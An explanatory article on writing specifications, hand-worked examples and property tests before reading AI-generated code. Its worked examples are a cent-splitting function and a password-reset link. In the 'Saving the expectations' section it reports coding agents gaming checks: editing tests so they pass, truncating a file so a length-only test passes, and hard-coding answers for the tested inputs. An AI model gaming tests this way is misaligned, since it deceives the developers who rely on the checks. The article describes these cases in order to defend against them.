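# Writing specifications and tests before viewing AI-generated code

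## What it means to set expectations before reading AI-written code

In expectations-first review, a person writes down what code should do, as a specification or as tests, before reading it. Programmers wrote tests ahead of code long before AI could program. The practice has a new use now that people must check so much code they did not write. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from AI agents.

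Suppose a developer runs a prize draw from a list of ticket numbers. If a number appears twice, somebody copied a ticket, so both entries must go. The developer asks a coding agent to "remove duplicates" and receives one tidy line of new code and a handful of tests, all of which pass. One test feeds in the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 and expects 1, 2, 3, 4. This is wrong for the draw, because it keeps one copy of ticket 2 when the result should be 1, 3, 4. The developer must now decide whether to accept the change, and sees no reason on the screen to reject it.

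*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the two readings of "remove duplicates" to illustrate code that looks right but departs from what the user meant. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) starts at the same moment, when tests have passed and a reviewer is looking at a compact change, and points out that the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behavior that matters.

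### Terms

A specification states what code must and must not do, in prose, examples or logic. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, adds that somebody must be able to inspect it. A written requirement counts, but an instruction such as "write assertions for this method" does not, because it leaves out the intended behavior. By that standard, "remove duplicates" barely qualifies. Lahiri's stricter version has two rules. Every number in the result must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must appear in the result. Each rule is a property, meaning that it must hold for every valid input. Even together, the rules allow the result to repeat a number. For the input 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, the result 1, 1, 3, 4 satisfies both.

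A test is a small program that runs the code on an input and checks the result against an expected one. The hard part is knowing what result to expect, and researchers call the source of the right answer an "oracle". Mughal and Bilal explain it with a function that identifies leap years. To judge whether the function should return "false" for 1900, the test's author needs a source for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. If that source is the code itself, the test can catch later changes to the code but not a fault that is already there. The agent in the prize draw had a milder form of this problem. It based its expected list on the same interpretation of the request that had produced the code, so the two were bound to agree.

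An AI assistant suggests code while a person programs, whereas a coding agent carries out a whole task, running tools and tests itself, and hands over the result. Lahiri describes the early assistants, from about 2021, as a form of autocomplete in which the developer looked at each suggestion and remained the main author. With agents, the developer has become a supervisor. Much of the evidence, however, comes from people accepting or rejecting single suggestions. Jarmak thinks such studies help to identify mechanisms but do not establish how those mechanisms behave when an agent edits several files over a long run.

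In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed change before the project accepts it, usually by reading a "diff", which shows the lines added and removed. Besides finding defects, review is also meant to spread knowledge through a team and keep control over what enters the product, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Agents have blurred the definition of review, because the developer who sets an agent to work could count as either a reviewer or an author reading their own work. The same paper reports that on the code-hosting site GitHub, 40.1% of agent-written changes were examined only by that developer. How these developers are classified determines whether agents' changes appear to get more or less independent review than people's changes. For expectations-first review, the label matters much less than whether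 the person has already seen the code.

### Two biases

Anchoring is the pull of a first-seen answer on a later judgment. Psychologists measure it by asking for an estimate, showing some advice and asking again. The "weight of advice" is then (final − initial) / (advice − initial). A doctor who first estimates 40%, sees an AI's figure of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after two weeks, with an AI's prediction in view. In the paper's statistical model, the prediction counted nearly as much as the expert's own earlier estimate. Some movement toward good advice is sensible, but someone who reads AI-written code before setting expectations has no initial estimate to weigh against it.

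Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person adopts a wrong output. Rosbach and colleagues measured errors of commission and found that experts gave up correct judgments for wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, although the AI improved their performance overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's mistakes less often when doing so took extra work. Programmers show the same habit. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers at work. One pasted in a complete program from a chatbot without reading it, saw it fail, and did the same with a second chatbot until something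 ran. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but thought it was more secure.

Anchoring and automation bias overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's advice as a form of automation bias. They are still worth distinguishing. Anchoring depends on what a person sees first, so changing the order can weaken it. That may not prevent automation bias, which depends on where the answer came from. A person who has written down the right expectation may still defer to the machine when the two disagree. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theoretical paper on the analysis of safety hazards, Siddique (2026) likewise expects that engineers who notice a hazard the AI left out will tend to doubt themselves.

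### Why finished code invites the wrong question

Zhou and colleagues describe AI as turning programming from producing solutions into evaluating them. Someone who writes a function has to consider, at least briefly, what it should do, but someone who receives one can skip that and ask only whether it looks right. That question is easier to answer, and AI-written code tends to look right. Agarwal and colleagues collected practitioners' accounts of this, including the remark that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". They also describe reviewers who infer the purpose of a change from the change itself, because no human author is there to explain it. This is close to circular, because a reader who infers from the prize-draw code that it is meant to keep one copy of each number will judge the code correct even if the draw needed something else.

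The worry about checking a program without setting expectations first is much older than AI-written code. O'Reilly's *Software Testing Principles*, an excerpt from the textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, warns that a tester who hasn't defined the expected output in advance will probably mistake a plausible wrong output for a correct one, because of "the eye seeing what it wants to see". The textbook recommends writing down the exact correct output for each input before running the program.

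Missing behavior is even harder to spot, because a diff doesn't show checks that nobody wrote. Siddique argues that reviewers of AI output drift toward verifying what is there because that work has an end and shows progress, while searching for what is missing does neither. The paper estimates that 60 to 70% of reviewers' effort goes to verification, but this figure was not measured for the purpose.

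None of this proves that reviewers of AI-written code usually ask the weaker question. Agarwal and colleagues built their theory from 3,100 blog articles and forum threads, using language models for the first round of sorting, and present it as something for others to test. Some evidence also points the other way. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63% of the 203 developers reported comparing an agent's output with the requirements, somewhat more than the 56% who inspected diffs. But the percentages don't show how definite those requirements were or whether anyone had written them down before the code arrived, and the answer depends on both.

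### Four arrangements

"Tests first" can describe different divisions of labor, which the table sorts by who supplies the expectations and when. "Independent" means that neither the code nor an AI's proposal has shaped the person's view of what the code should do.

| Arrangement | Who writes the expectations | When | Independent human judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person first | The person who wants the code | Before any code exists | Yes |
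| Blind reviewer | A reviewer | After the code exists, before opening it | Yes |
| Approval | An AI, with a person accepting or rejecting | Before the person relies on the code | In part |
| Agent alone | The agent | During its own run | No |

When the person goes first, they can set expectations as prose, examples or finished tests, and the AI then writes code to meet them. But these expectations can easily lose their independence from AI. Several practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) draft their plan in conversation with the agent, or send a specification to a second model for better ideas. This may well improve the plan, but a specification that a model largely wrote and a person accepted with little scrutiny counts as approval, even if it was written before the code.

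The blind reviewer sets expectations later, after the agent has written the change. The reviewer reads the original request, writes down what a correct change must do, and then opens the diff. The reviewer also has to leave the agent's summary unread until then, because it contains the agent's interpretation. Jarmak classifies this kind of step as a "cognitive forcing function", which makes a person think when they would otherwise go along with the machine.

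Researchers who study medical and other decisions call the same order "human-first" and have found mixed results. According to *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who commit to a provisional answer rely less on wrong AI advice, but experts who work this way also make less use of advice that is better than their own answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a radiology study, participants who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and were less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed. The extra step did not lengthen the task. A judgment formed without the AI's influence can still be wrong. Correct code will fail a mistaken test, so a reviewer has to be willing to suspect the test.

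Approving tests that an AI proposes is an intermediate case. TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, has a model write several candidate programs, along with tests on which the candidates disagree. Asked for the elements that two lists share, it might show the user the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 and propose the answer 2, 2. A user who wants each shared element only once says no, and the system discards the programs that return 2, 2. The user decides how the program should behave without reading any code. However, the AI chooses the cases and proposes an answer for each, so the tests can still anchor the user's judgment. The user also won't be asked about any case the model fails to generate.

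When an agent works alone, no human judgment goes into its tests or code, even if it writes the tests first. *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls this by far the most common way to combine AI with test-driven development, the practice of writing code in small steps that each begin with a failing test. The article questions why the test should still come first when no person is involved between the test and the code. Writing the test first makes a human programmer pause and give some thought to how the code will behave in use, whereas an agent can produce the test at the same instant as it plans the implementation. The agent's tests may still catch small mistakes, but *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which tests that a model generated from faulty code inherited the faults.

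### Three benefits that come apart

Advocates of writing expectations first tend to promise three benefits at once: better instructions, an automatic check, and a less biased human reader. A precise specification or a set of tests leaves the model less to guess. A computer can run the tests against the code repeatedly. The reader comes to the code with a standard that wasn't derived from it.

Better instructions for the model, an automatic check on the code, and protection against anchoring can each occur without the others. A developer who puts a careful specification in the prompt but never looks at the result only gives the model better instructions. Tests that a colleague writes after studying the finished code still provide an automatic check, though they may treat its mistakes as correct behavior. A reviewer who writes down a few expectations before opening a diff gets any protection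 against anchoring this offers, but has no test to run and doesn't affect what the model writes.

Practitioners' reports rarely separate the reasons why writing a specification first might make review easier. One developer quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* finds that code built from one's own specification takes far less effort to review. The model may have made fewer mistakes, the developer may have found the code familiar after already choosing the approach, or the developer may have known which cases to look for. Only the last explanation would make the developer better at finding faults, and the first two could make a reviewer less careful than the code requires. Similarly, a study in which models solve more problems when their prompts include tests suggests that tests help the model, but it doesn't show whether a person who wrote those tests would spot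 a fault that the tests missed.

The case for expectations-first review therefore depends on how often people accept AI-written code that is insecure or wrong, and on whether committing to expectations beforehand helps them find the defects. A high acceptance rate would show that there is a problem, but not that this practice solves it. Testing the practice would require people of similar skill to judge the same code, some after writing down what it should do and others by reading it straight away. The researchers would have to count the faults each group finds and, given the radiology result, how often each group rejects sound code.

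## How to write the expectations, with a worked example

Expectations-first review takes eight steps, and the reviewer finishes the first five before seeing any code:

1. Restate the task.
2. List normal, boundary and forbidden cases.
3. Write a few examples and work out the answers by hand.
4. Write properties that must hold for every valid input.
5. Save the expectations where the agent cannot edit them.
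6. Open the code and run it against the expectations.
7. Sort each mismatch into "code wrong", "expectation wrong" or "task ambiguous".
8. Read the code for what the tests did not cover.

A small function can illustrate them. `allocate(total_cents, weights)` splits a payment among several people in proportion to their weights, so weights of 1 and 3 give one person a quarter of the money and the other the rest. This is difficult because nobody can pay out a fraction of a cent. *Allocation*, a documentation page for the PHP library Money, gives the example of an owner and an investor who split a profit of 5 cents 70/30. Their exact shares are 3.5 and 1.5 cents. Rounding both up pays out 6 cents, and rounding both down leaves a cent over.

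### Restating the task

Suppose the agent's instruction was "write a function that splits a payment by weight". The reviewer might restate it as "Divide the total among the recipients in proportion to their weights. Return whole cents, in the same order as the weights. The shares must add up to the total, and recipients with equal weights must get amounts that differ by at most one cent." The last sentence adds two rules that the instruction left out. The reviewer can add them because they know what payments are for, and so know that no money should be lost and that no recipient should get noticeably less than another with the same weight.

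Real Python, a tutorial site, also tells reviewers to work out the goal of AI-written code before reading it. It suggests checking the issue ticket, feature specification, original prompt or change description. The change description is a poor source if the agent wrote it, because it contains the agent's interpretation of the task. Asking the agent to restate the code's purpose, which Real Python suggests as a starting point, has the same drawback.

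The restatement is more useful once the reviewer has divided it into separate requirements, each of which the code can meet or miss. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses this method to audit agents' work. An AI model breaks the task description into single requirements and notes whether any existing test covers each one. A reviewer can do the same on paper. For `allocate`, the list has five entries: whole cents, matching order, proportional shares, a correct sum, and near-equal treatment of equals.

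### Listing the cases

Normal cases are the ones the requester had in mind, such as splitting 100 cents over weights of 1 and 3. Passing them is weak evidence that the code is correct, according to Formation, a company that trains software engineers. Its example is a function that divides a list into pages. Ten items at five per page produced three pages instead of two. The count was wrong only when the items filled the last page exactly, so a reviewer who tried eleven items would have missed the bug.

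For `allocate`, the boundary cases include a total of zero, a single recipient, fewer cents than recipients, and a recipient whose weight is zero. Forbidden cases are inputs that the function should reject, such as an empty list, a negative weight, or weights that are all zero and so give no proportions. The reviewer should also write down how the function should reject them. Formation's function stopped when the page size was zero, but with a different error from the one in its specification, so code written to catch the specified error would have missed it.

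Writing out these cases often exposes a gap in the task. The documentation for Dinero.js, a JavaScript library for handling money, says that weights can be zero and that those recipients get nothing, even when there are leftover cents. A few lines later, it says that all weights must be positive. A programmer who read only the later sentence might reject a list that the library accepts. The reviewer also has to know whether a total of −100 passed to `allocate` is a legitimate refund or a mistake, which the one-line instruction doesn't specify. Asking the requester takes less work before the code exists.

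### Working out examples by hand

The reviewer should work out each example's answer from the task, without running any version of the function or asking a model. When 100 cents are split by weights of 1 and 3, the answer is 25 and 75. When 101 cents are split by weights of 1, 1 and 0, the last person gets nothing and the other two get 50 and 51, in either order.

When 100 cents are split over three equal weights, each exact share is 33⅓ cents, so three shares of 33 leave one cent over. The task doesn't say who gets this cent, so the natural expectation of 34, 33, 33 is too strict. Code that returns 33, 33, 34 meets every stated requirement but would fail the test.

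Libraries handle the odd cent differently. The documentation for a Ruby library, RubyDoc.info's *Method*, gives 34, 33, 33 and explains that people listed earlier tend to receive the extra cents. If the team has adopted that rule, it is part of the task and the strict test is correct. The e-commerce company Shopify has three rules in its own library. In Shopify's *Create new :nearest strategy for Money::Allocator*, a split of $10.55 in the proportions 25, 50 and 25 can come out as $2.64, $5.28 and $2.63, as $2.63, $5.28 and $2.64, or as $2.64, $5.27 and $2.64, all of which add up to $10.55.

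*Automated, Targeted Testing of Property-Based Testing Predicates* (2021) calls tasks like this "relational", meaning that one input can have several valid outputs, and lists sorting and making change among many examples. An exact expected answer suits such a task only when the chosen input has a single valid output, as 100 cents over 1 and 3 does.

To help catch tests that are too strict, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) suggests asking whether they would pass every correct program written by competent developers who had read the specification but had seen neither the tests nor the original solution. A test that requires 34, 33, 33 fails this check, since a sensible developer might hand out leftover cents from the end of the list.

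Aggarwal and Hu asked two AI models this question about two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which are used to score coding agents with tests the agents never see. Both models judged the tests too strict in 23% of the Verified tasks and 35% of the public Pro tasks. One task was to stop a date-entry form from crashing when somebody submitted an enormous number. The test required the program to return the exact text "0-0-0", which was not in the task description.

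Engineers found the same fault when they audited 138 tasks for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in another 18.8% they checked for features missing from the task description. These shares are probably higher than in ordinary tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that one of its models often failed. The tests came from the change that originally fixed each problem, so the people who wrote them usually had one solution in mind. Someone who writes expectations first has no finished code to copy from, but can still imagine a particular solution and write a test that only this solution would pass.

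### Writing properties

Properties get around the problem of the odd cent, because they describe what all the right answers have in common. Two of the reviewer's rules for `allocate` translate directly into code:

```python
def check(total_cents, weights):
    shares = allocate(total_cents, weights)
    assert sum(shares) == total_cents
    for w1, s1 in zip(weights, shares):
        for w2, s2 in zip(weights, shares):
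            if w1 == w2:
                assert abs(s1 - s2) <= 1
```

The first `assert` stops the test if the shares don't add up to the total. The loops compare every pair of recipients, and the second `assert` stops the test if two recipients with equal weights get amounts more than a cent apart. This check accepts 34, 33, 33 in any order.

The reviewer can run the check on a few chosen inputs or use a property-based testing library, which generates the inputs. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of a property-based test: a generator that produces valid inputs and an oracle that judges each result. Hypothesis, a Python library, tries 100 inputs by default. When one fails, it searches for a smaller input that also fails, so the reviewer might see 2 cents and three people where the first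 failure involved thousands of cents and a long list. The generator must exclude the listed forbidden cases, because a failure on an input that the function isn't required to handle is usually a false alarm.

It is easy to write an incomplete property. Naziri and colleagues give the example of a test that checks only that a sorting program's output is in order, so a program that loses half of the items can still pass. Wrenn, Nelson and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Using Relational Problems to Teach Property-Based Testing*, found this kind of gap in 34 of 202 checks that students wrote for a sorting program.

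The two rules for `allocate` have a gap too. Given 100 cents and weights of 1 and 3, a function that returns 50 and 50 passes, because the sum is right and no two weights are equal. The requirement for proportional shares, one of the five, still has no property. The reviewer can add one that requires every share to be within one cent of total × weight ÷ (sum of weights). For weights of 1 and 3, the exact shares are 25 and 75, so returning 50 and 50 now fails.

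A property can also be too strict, even when it seems reasonable. One example is the rule that reordering the weights should simply reorder the shares, so that nobody gains by being listed first. No function that always gives the same answer to the same input can satisfy this rule for 100 cents over three equal weights. If the function returns 34, 33, 33, swapping the first two weights leaves the input unchanged, so it must return 34, 33, 33 again, but the rule now requires 33, 34, 33. The PHP library also breaks the rule. It splits the 5-cent profit into 4 cents for the owner and 1 for the investor when the owner is listed first, but 3 for the owner and 2 for the investor when the investor is listed first.

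For reviewers who don't know where to start, Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, lists kinds of property that recur across projects:

- A value survives encoding and decoding unchanged.
- Some quantity stays fixed, as in "Money in is money out".
- Doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once.
- A fast function gives the same results as a slow, simple one.

### Choosing between examples, properties and prose

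Examples are the best place to begin, because a person can check them without knowing how to program. They also help expose misunderstandings. The line "1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 3, 4" would have settled what "remove duplicates" meant in the prize draw. But each example covers only one input, and the writer has to think of it.

Properties take more abstract thinking to write than examples, but they are worth the effort when a task has many valid answers or more inputs than anyone could list. If a reviewer can't find a good property, a few well-chosen examples are better than a property that almost any program would satisfy.

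Prose is for requirements that a computer can't easily check, such as "a new colleague should be able to follow this" or "don't store customers' names". The reviewer has to check these by reading, so each sentence should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the code complies. For `allocate`, a sensible set of expectations is the three properties, a few examples for zero weights and forbidden inputs, and one sentence of prose: "The function only calculates; it must not save or send anything."

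### Saving the expectations

Before opening the code, the reviewer saves a dated copy of the expectations where the agent cannot edit it, such as in a separate repository or a protected folder. The computer that runs the final checks should use that copy, because an agent with permission to edit the tests can make a failing test pass by changing it.

Protecting the file does not prevent every shortcut. Yao and colleagues describe a task in which one compressed file had to be smaller than another. The agent's code cut bytes off the end of the file until it was small enough, which made it impossible to decompress. The test passed because it compared only the lengths. Agents can also write code that checks for the tested inputs and returns the expected answers. Randomly generated inputs make this harder. Withholding some of the examples from the agent does too, but examples in the prompt also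 help clarify the task.

The saved copy is also a check on the reviewer. If the reviewer later decides an expectation was wrong and changes it, the dated copy makes the change visible and prompts the reviewer to explain it.

### Running two versions

It helps to run the tests once without the new code. Yao and colleagues do this in their audits, because a test that passes before the change can't show that the change works. For a new function, the reviewer can run the tests on a stand-in that returns only zeros and confirm that they fail.

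Suppose the agent delivers version A, which rounds each share to the nearest cent:

```python
def allocate(total_cents, weights):
    return [round(total_cents * w / sum(weights)) for w in weights]
```

Version B rounds every share down and gives whatever remains to the last person:

```python
def allocate(total_cents, weights):
    shares = [total_cents * w // sum(weights) for w in weights]
    shares[-1] += total_cents - sum(shares)
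    return shares
```

Both versions are short, tidy and wrong.

| Total and weights | Version A | Version B | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 over 1, 3 | 25, 75 | 25, 75 | 25, 75 |
| 100 over 1, 1, 1 | 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 34 | 33, 33 and 34 in any order |
| 200 over 1, 1, 1 | 67, 67, 67 | 66, 66, 68 | 66, 67 and 67 in any order |
| 101 over 1, 1, 0 | 50, 50, 0 | 50, 50, 1 | 50, 51, 0 or 51, 50, 0 |

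Version A loses a cent when it splits 100 cents three ways and creates one when it splits 200. The rule that shares must add up to the total catches both errors.

Suppose a reviewer reads version A before writing any tests. The code divides 100 by 3, gets 33⅓ and rounds to 33, and the reviewer can confirm each step. A test that expects 33, 33, 33 then seems right, and it passes. The code correctly calculates a third of 100 to the nearest cent, but the reviewer relied on the code to decide that this was the right calculation. The test will also reject the correct answer, 33, 33, 34, when somebody fixes the function.

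Version B shows why one good example may not be enough. It passes with 100 cents because only one cent remains after rounding down. With 200 cents, two remain, and the last person receives both. When the weights are equal, version B breaks the rule whenever two or more cents are left over. This happens for one total in three with three people, and for eight in ten with ten people. It never happens with two people, so a reviewer who tried only two-way splits would not find the fault even by testing every total.

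Generated inputs can miss it too. A generator that draws weights at random from a wide range will seldom produce equal ones, so the rule about equal weights will seldom be tested. The reviewer should set the generator to produce lists of equal weights some of the time. In the last row of the table, version B gives a cent to someone with a weight of zero. Its output of 50, 50, 1 has the right sum, gives equal shares to equal weights and keeps every share within a cent of its exact value. It therefore satisfies all three properties, and only the hand-worked example catches the mistake.

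*A Functional Approach to Penny-Precise Allocation*, by the investment company Betterment, explains a correct version, which rounds every share down and then hands out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the shares that lost the largest fractions in rounding. When 200 cents are split over three equal weights, each share loses two thirds of a cent, which leaves two cents to hand out. Two people get an extra cent each, so the result is 67, 67 and 66 in some order.

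### Sorting the mismatches

When the code and an expectation disagree, the reviewer has to find out why before changing anything. Wrenn and colleagues teach their students that a failed test usually means a faulty program and sometimes a faulty test, but that both may be fine if the problem has several valid answers. The audit instructions in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) add that the files or software around the code may conflict with the task. A reviewer should rule that out first, since a missing library can make every test fail.

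**The code is wrong** when it fails an expectation that follows from the task, as version B does when it returns 66, 66, 68. The reviewer then sends the failing input back to the agent or fixes the code, and leaves the expectation unchanged.

**The expectation is wrong.** The reviewer made an arithmetic error, asked for something impossible, or insisted on one of several acceptable answers. For example, if the requester doesn't mind who receives the extra cent, an expectation of 34, 33, 33 is too strict, and the fix is to loosen it. People do make mistakes when stating expected results, so this possibility is worth checking.

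A task is ambiguous when both readings fit the request and the choice between them matters to someone. Shopify had this problem when it split amounts into one ninth and eight ninths. For a dollar, the shares are about 11.1 and 88.9 cents. The library's usual rule gave the leftover cent to the first share, making it 12 cents, and some merchants thought this was an overcharge. Arithmetic doesn't settle whether the split should be 12 and 88 or 11 and 89, so someone with authority over the product has to choose, and the reviewer then adds the decision to the specification. Shopify added a rule that gives the cent to the share nearest the next whole cent, and kept the old rule as the default.

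Anchoring can return during sorting, because the reviewer has now seen the code's output. A reviewer who sees 33, 33, 33 may think "of course, it rounds" and blame the expectation. It helps to change an expectation only for a reason that the reviewer could explain to someone who hadn't seen the code. "The task doesn't specify who gets the odd cent" is such a reason, but "the function rounds each share" is not.

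Loosening an expectation can make it accept faulty code. Aggarwal and Hu had a model relax the tests in tasks that their method had marked as too strict, and 61% of the agents' previously rejected solutions then passed. When they forced the model to relax tests that had seemed fair, 29% of rejected solutions also passed, though some of those may have been correct. After loosening an expectation, the reviewer should check that it still rejects a known wrong answer. For `allocate`, two such answers are 33, 33, 33 and 66, 66, 68.

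An outdated expectation may produce no mismatch. In *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, Eisele (2026) describes changing a limit in a shopping-cart policy from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed, and every requirement still had a test linked to it, but nobody had put the new number into the tests. When a decision changes, someone has to revisit the expectations even if every test passes.

### Expectations for a password-reset link

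Security requirements are mostly about what must not happen, and a person who tries a feature in the ordinary way won't notice when one is missing. Suppose an agent is adding a "forgot your password?" page that emails the user a link. The reviewer could write these expectations before looking:

- **The link expires.** If the limit is one hour, a link works after 59 minutes and fails after 61. A test can move a simulated clock forward.
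- **The link works once.** After someone has used it to set a new password, a further attempt with the same link fails.
- **Nobody can guess the link.** Its secret part comes from a random number generator designed for security and is long enough to make guessing hopeless.
- **The page does not reveal whether an account exists.** It gives the same reply to a registered and an unregistered email address.

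The reviewer also needs to include the ordinary expectation that a fresh link lets its owner set a new password. Without it, a page that never sends a working link would meet every other expectation on the list.

Expiry and single use are easy to turn into tests, but the requirement that links be hard to guess is not. A test could create 10,000 links and confirm that no two match, but a program that numbers the links 1, 2, 3 and scrambles each number with a published formula would pass. An attacker who knew the formula could work out the next link. The reviewer has to leave this requirement in prose and check it by finding the line of code that creates the secret.

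The rule about revealing accounts falls in between. A test can compare the wording of the two replies, but their timing may also differ. If the program sends the email before it answers, registered addresses get a slower reply, and somebody with a list of addresses could use the delay to learn which ones have accounts. Writing the expectation as "does not reveal" rather than only "shows the same message" gives the reviewer a reason to check the timing as well as the wording.

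### Reading for what the tests did not cover

Code can pass its tests and still break a requirement of the task. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 solutions from AI agents that had passed all the official tests in five sets of programming tasks, and found that 34.4% of them broke a requirement. For each violation, their tool produced a new test that the agent's solution failed and the known correct solution passed. Developers reviewing everyday work rarely have a known correct solution, so they still have to read the code after running the tests.

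Several kinds of problem require reading the code. The plainest is poor readability. Real Python gives the example of a function named `process(data)` that keeps only the active rows of a table. It works, but the next programmer can't tell from the name what it does. Reading can also reveal design problems, such as a function that returns correct answers but is in the wrong part of the program or duplicates an existing one. Beck, who popularized test-driven development, gives code review two purposes in AI-assisted work: checking that a change does what the person intended, and watching whether the code as a whole remains easy to change. Writing expectations in advance helps much more with the first than with the second.

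Unrequested behavior is harder to anticipate, because no one can list everything that code shouldn't do. A version of `allocate` might return perfect shares, satisfy all three properties, and still write every payment to a log that half the company can read. One way to look for such additions is to use a tool that marks which parts of the code ran during the tests. Yao and colleagues call paths that the official tests never run "ghost branches", and they check whether the task requires each one. This won't expose the log if the logging lines run on every payment, because the tests will run them too. The reviewer therefore also has to read the code that ran and check it against the sentence "the function only calculates".

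The hardest gap to close is a rule the reviewer doesn't know. A tax regulation might determine who receives a leftover cent, or a contract might forbid splitting payments below a certain size. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will leave it out of the expectations, and an agent working from the same request will probably leave it out of the code. Reading the code may not reveal the omission. The remedy is to show the expectations to someone who knows the business, who can check a list of examples even if they can't read code.

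Reviewers also do substantial work that a list of expected results can't replace, such as spreading knowledge through a team. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects.

Reading order matters when time is short. Real Python recommends starting with the riskiest parts, such as security checks and code that handles user input, and warns that most people lose focus after about 400 lines or an hour.

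### How much to write

Few teams could carry out all eight steps for every change. Osmani argues that how thoroughly a team reviews a change should depend on how hard it is to check and how hard it would be to undo a failure that the checks miss. He helps build a coding tool and acknowledges that he isn't neutral, but the principle doesn't depend on trusting such tools. A wrong column heading in an internal report does little harm because the first person to notice can correct it, but a leaked password or a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to take back.

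For the column heading, one sentence saying what should change is enough, perhaps with a single example. Writing properties would take longer than fixing any likely mistake. Code that moves money, controls access or deletes data justifies the full procedure, including forbidden cases, generated inputs and a second person to check the hand-worked answers. It may also justify mutation testing, which means adding small faults to the code to see whether the tests fail. If someone changes `allocate` to pay the last person one cent too many and every test still passes, the expectations need more work.

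Size is a poor guide to risk. Version A is a single line of arithmetic, which a reviewer could easily approve without checking closely as part of a large change, but a shop might run it on every sale. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which draws on design work with 17 practitioners and a survey of 43 software professionals, recommends matching effort to the risk of each part of a change. A reviewer facing a thousand new lines could write detailed expectations for the twenty that handle payments and a sentence or two for the rest. Before seeing the code, the reviewer has to judge from the task which parts will be risky, then add expectations if the agent changed something unexpected.

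Each expectation takes time to write, may itself be wrong, and needs updating when the product changes, so adding more is not always better. A long list of exact answers like 34, 33, 33 can create more work than it saves, because harmless changes to the code cause test failures that somebody has to investigate. After enough false alarms, people may start editing the tests to match the code.

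## When tests and code share the same errors: theory and experiments on models

A fault escapes when the code is wrong and no test exposes it. Suppose an AI gets 7.6% of a project's requirements wrong, and the tests would miss an error in 20% of the requirements. If code and tests fail independently, 1.52% of requirements will end up with an undetected fault, which is the product of the two rates. But failures in code and tests are often correlated, because a requirement that is hard to program tends to be hard to test as well.

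### The calculation

Suppose that 80% of the requirements are easy and 20% are hard, like the odd cent in `allocate`:

| Requirements | Share of total | Code is wrong | Test misses the fault | Fault escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 20% | 3.76% |

Within both the easy and hard groups, code and tests fail independently, so each group's escape rate is the product of the two rates before it. The overall escape rate is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 18% = 3.76%. This is about 2.5 times what the simple multiplication predicted, although the average error rates are unchanged, because the mistakes in the code and the gaps in the tests now fall in the same places. The hard requirements account for 96% of the escapes.

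The general formula is:

escape rate = (average rate of wrong code × average rate of missed faults) + covariance

Covariance measures how much two rates rise and fall together. To calculate it, subtract the overall average of each rate from the rate for each group of requirements, multiply the two differences for each group, and take the weighted average of the products. Here it is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.076) × (0.10 − 0.20) + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.076) × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points. Adding this to 1.52% gives 3.76%.

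Shared difficulty can also make tests look better than they are. If someone evaluated these tests by planting one fault in every requirement, the tests would miss 20% of the planted faults. But most of the AI's own faults are in the hard requirements, so the tests would miss 49% of the faults actually in the code.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) mathematically analyzed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer compares the outputs, usually taking the majority answer. They defined an input's difficulty as the chance that a program picked at random from all those people might write would fail on it. The chance that two separately written programs both fail is the square of the average difficulty, plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so in practice even programmers who never communicate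 will produce programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

When most inputs are easy, two versions can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a hypothetical program with five possible inputs, one of which makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. A single version fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail 0.0034% of the time, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher.

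Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to teams that use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between what one team finds difficult and what the other does. This suits code and tests better, because writing a test is a different task from writing the program. It also allows a more hopeful outcome, since covariance can be negative. For example, if another tester misses 22% of faults in the easy requirements and 12% in the hard ones, this tester still misses 20% on average, but only 1.07% of requirements end up with an undetected fault, fewer than independence would give.

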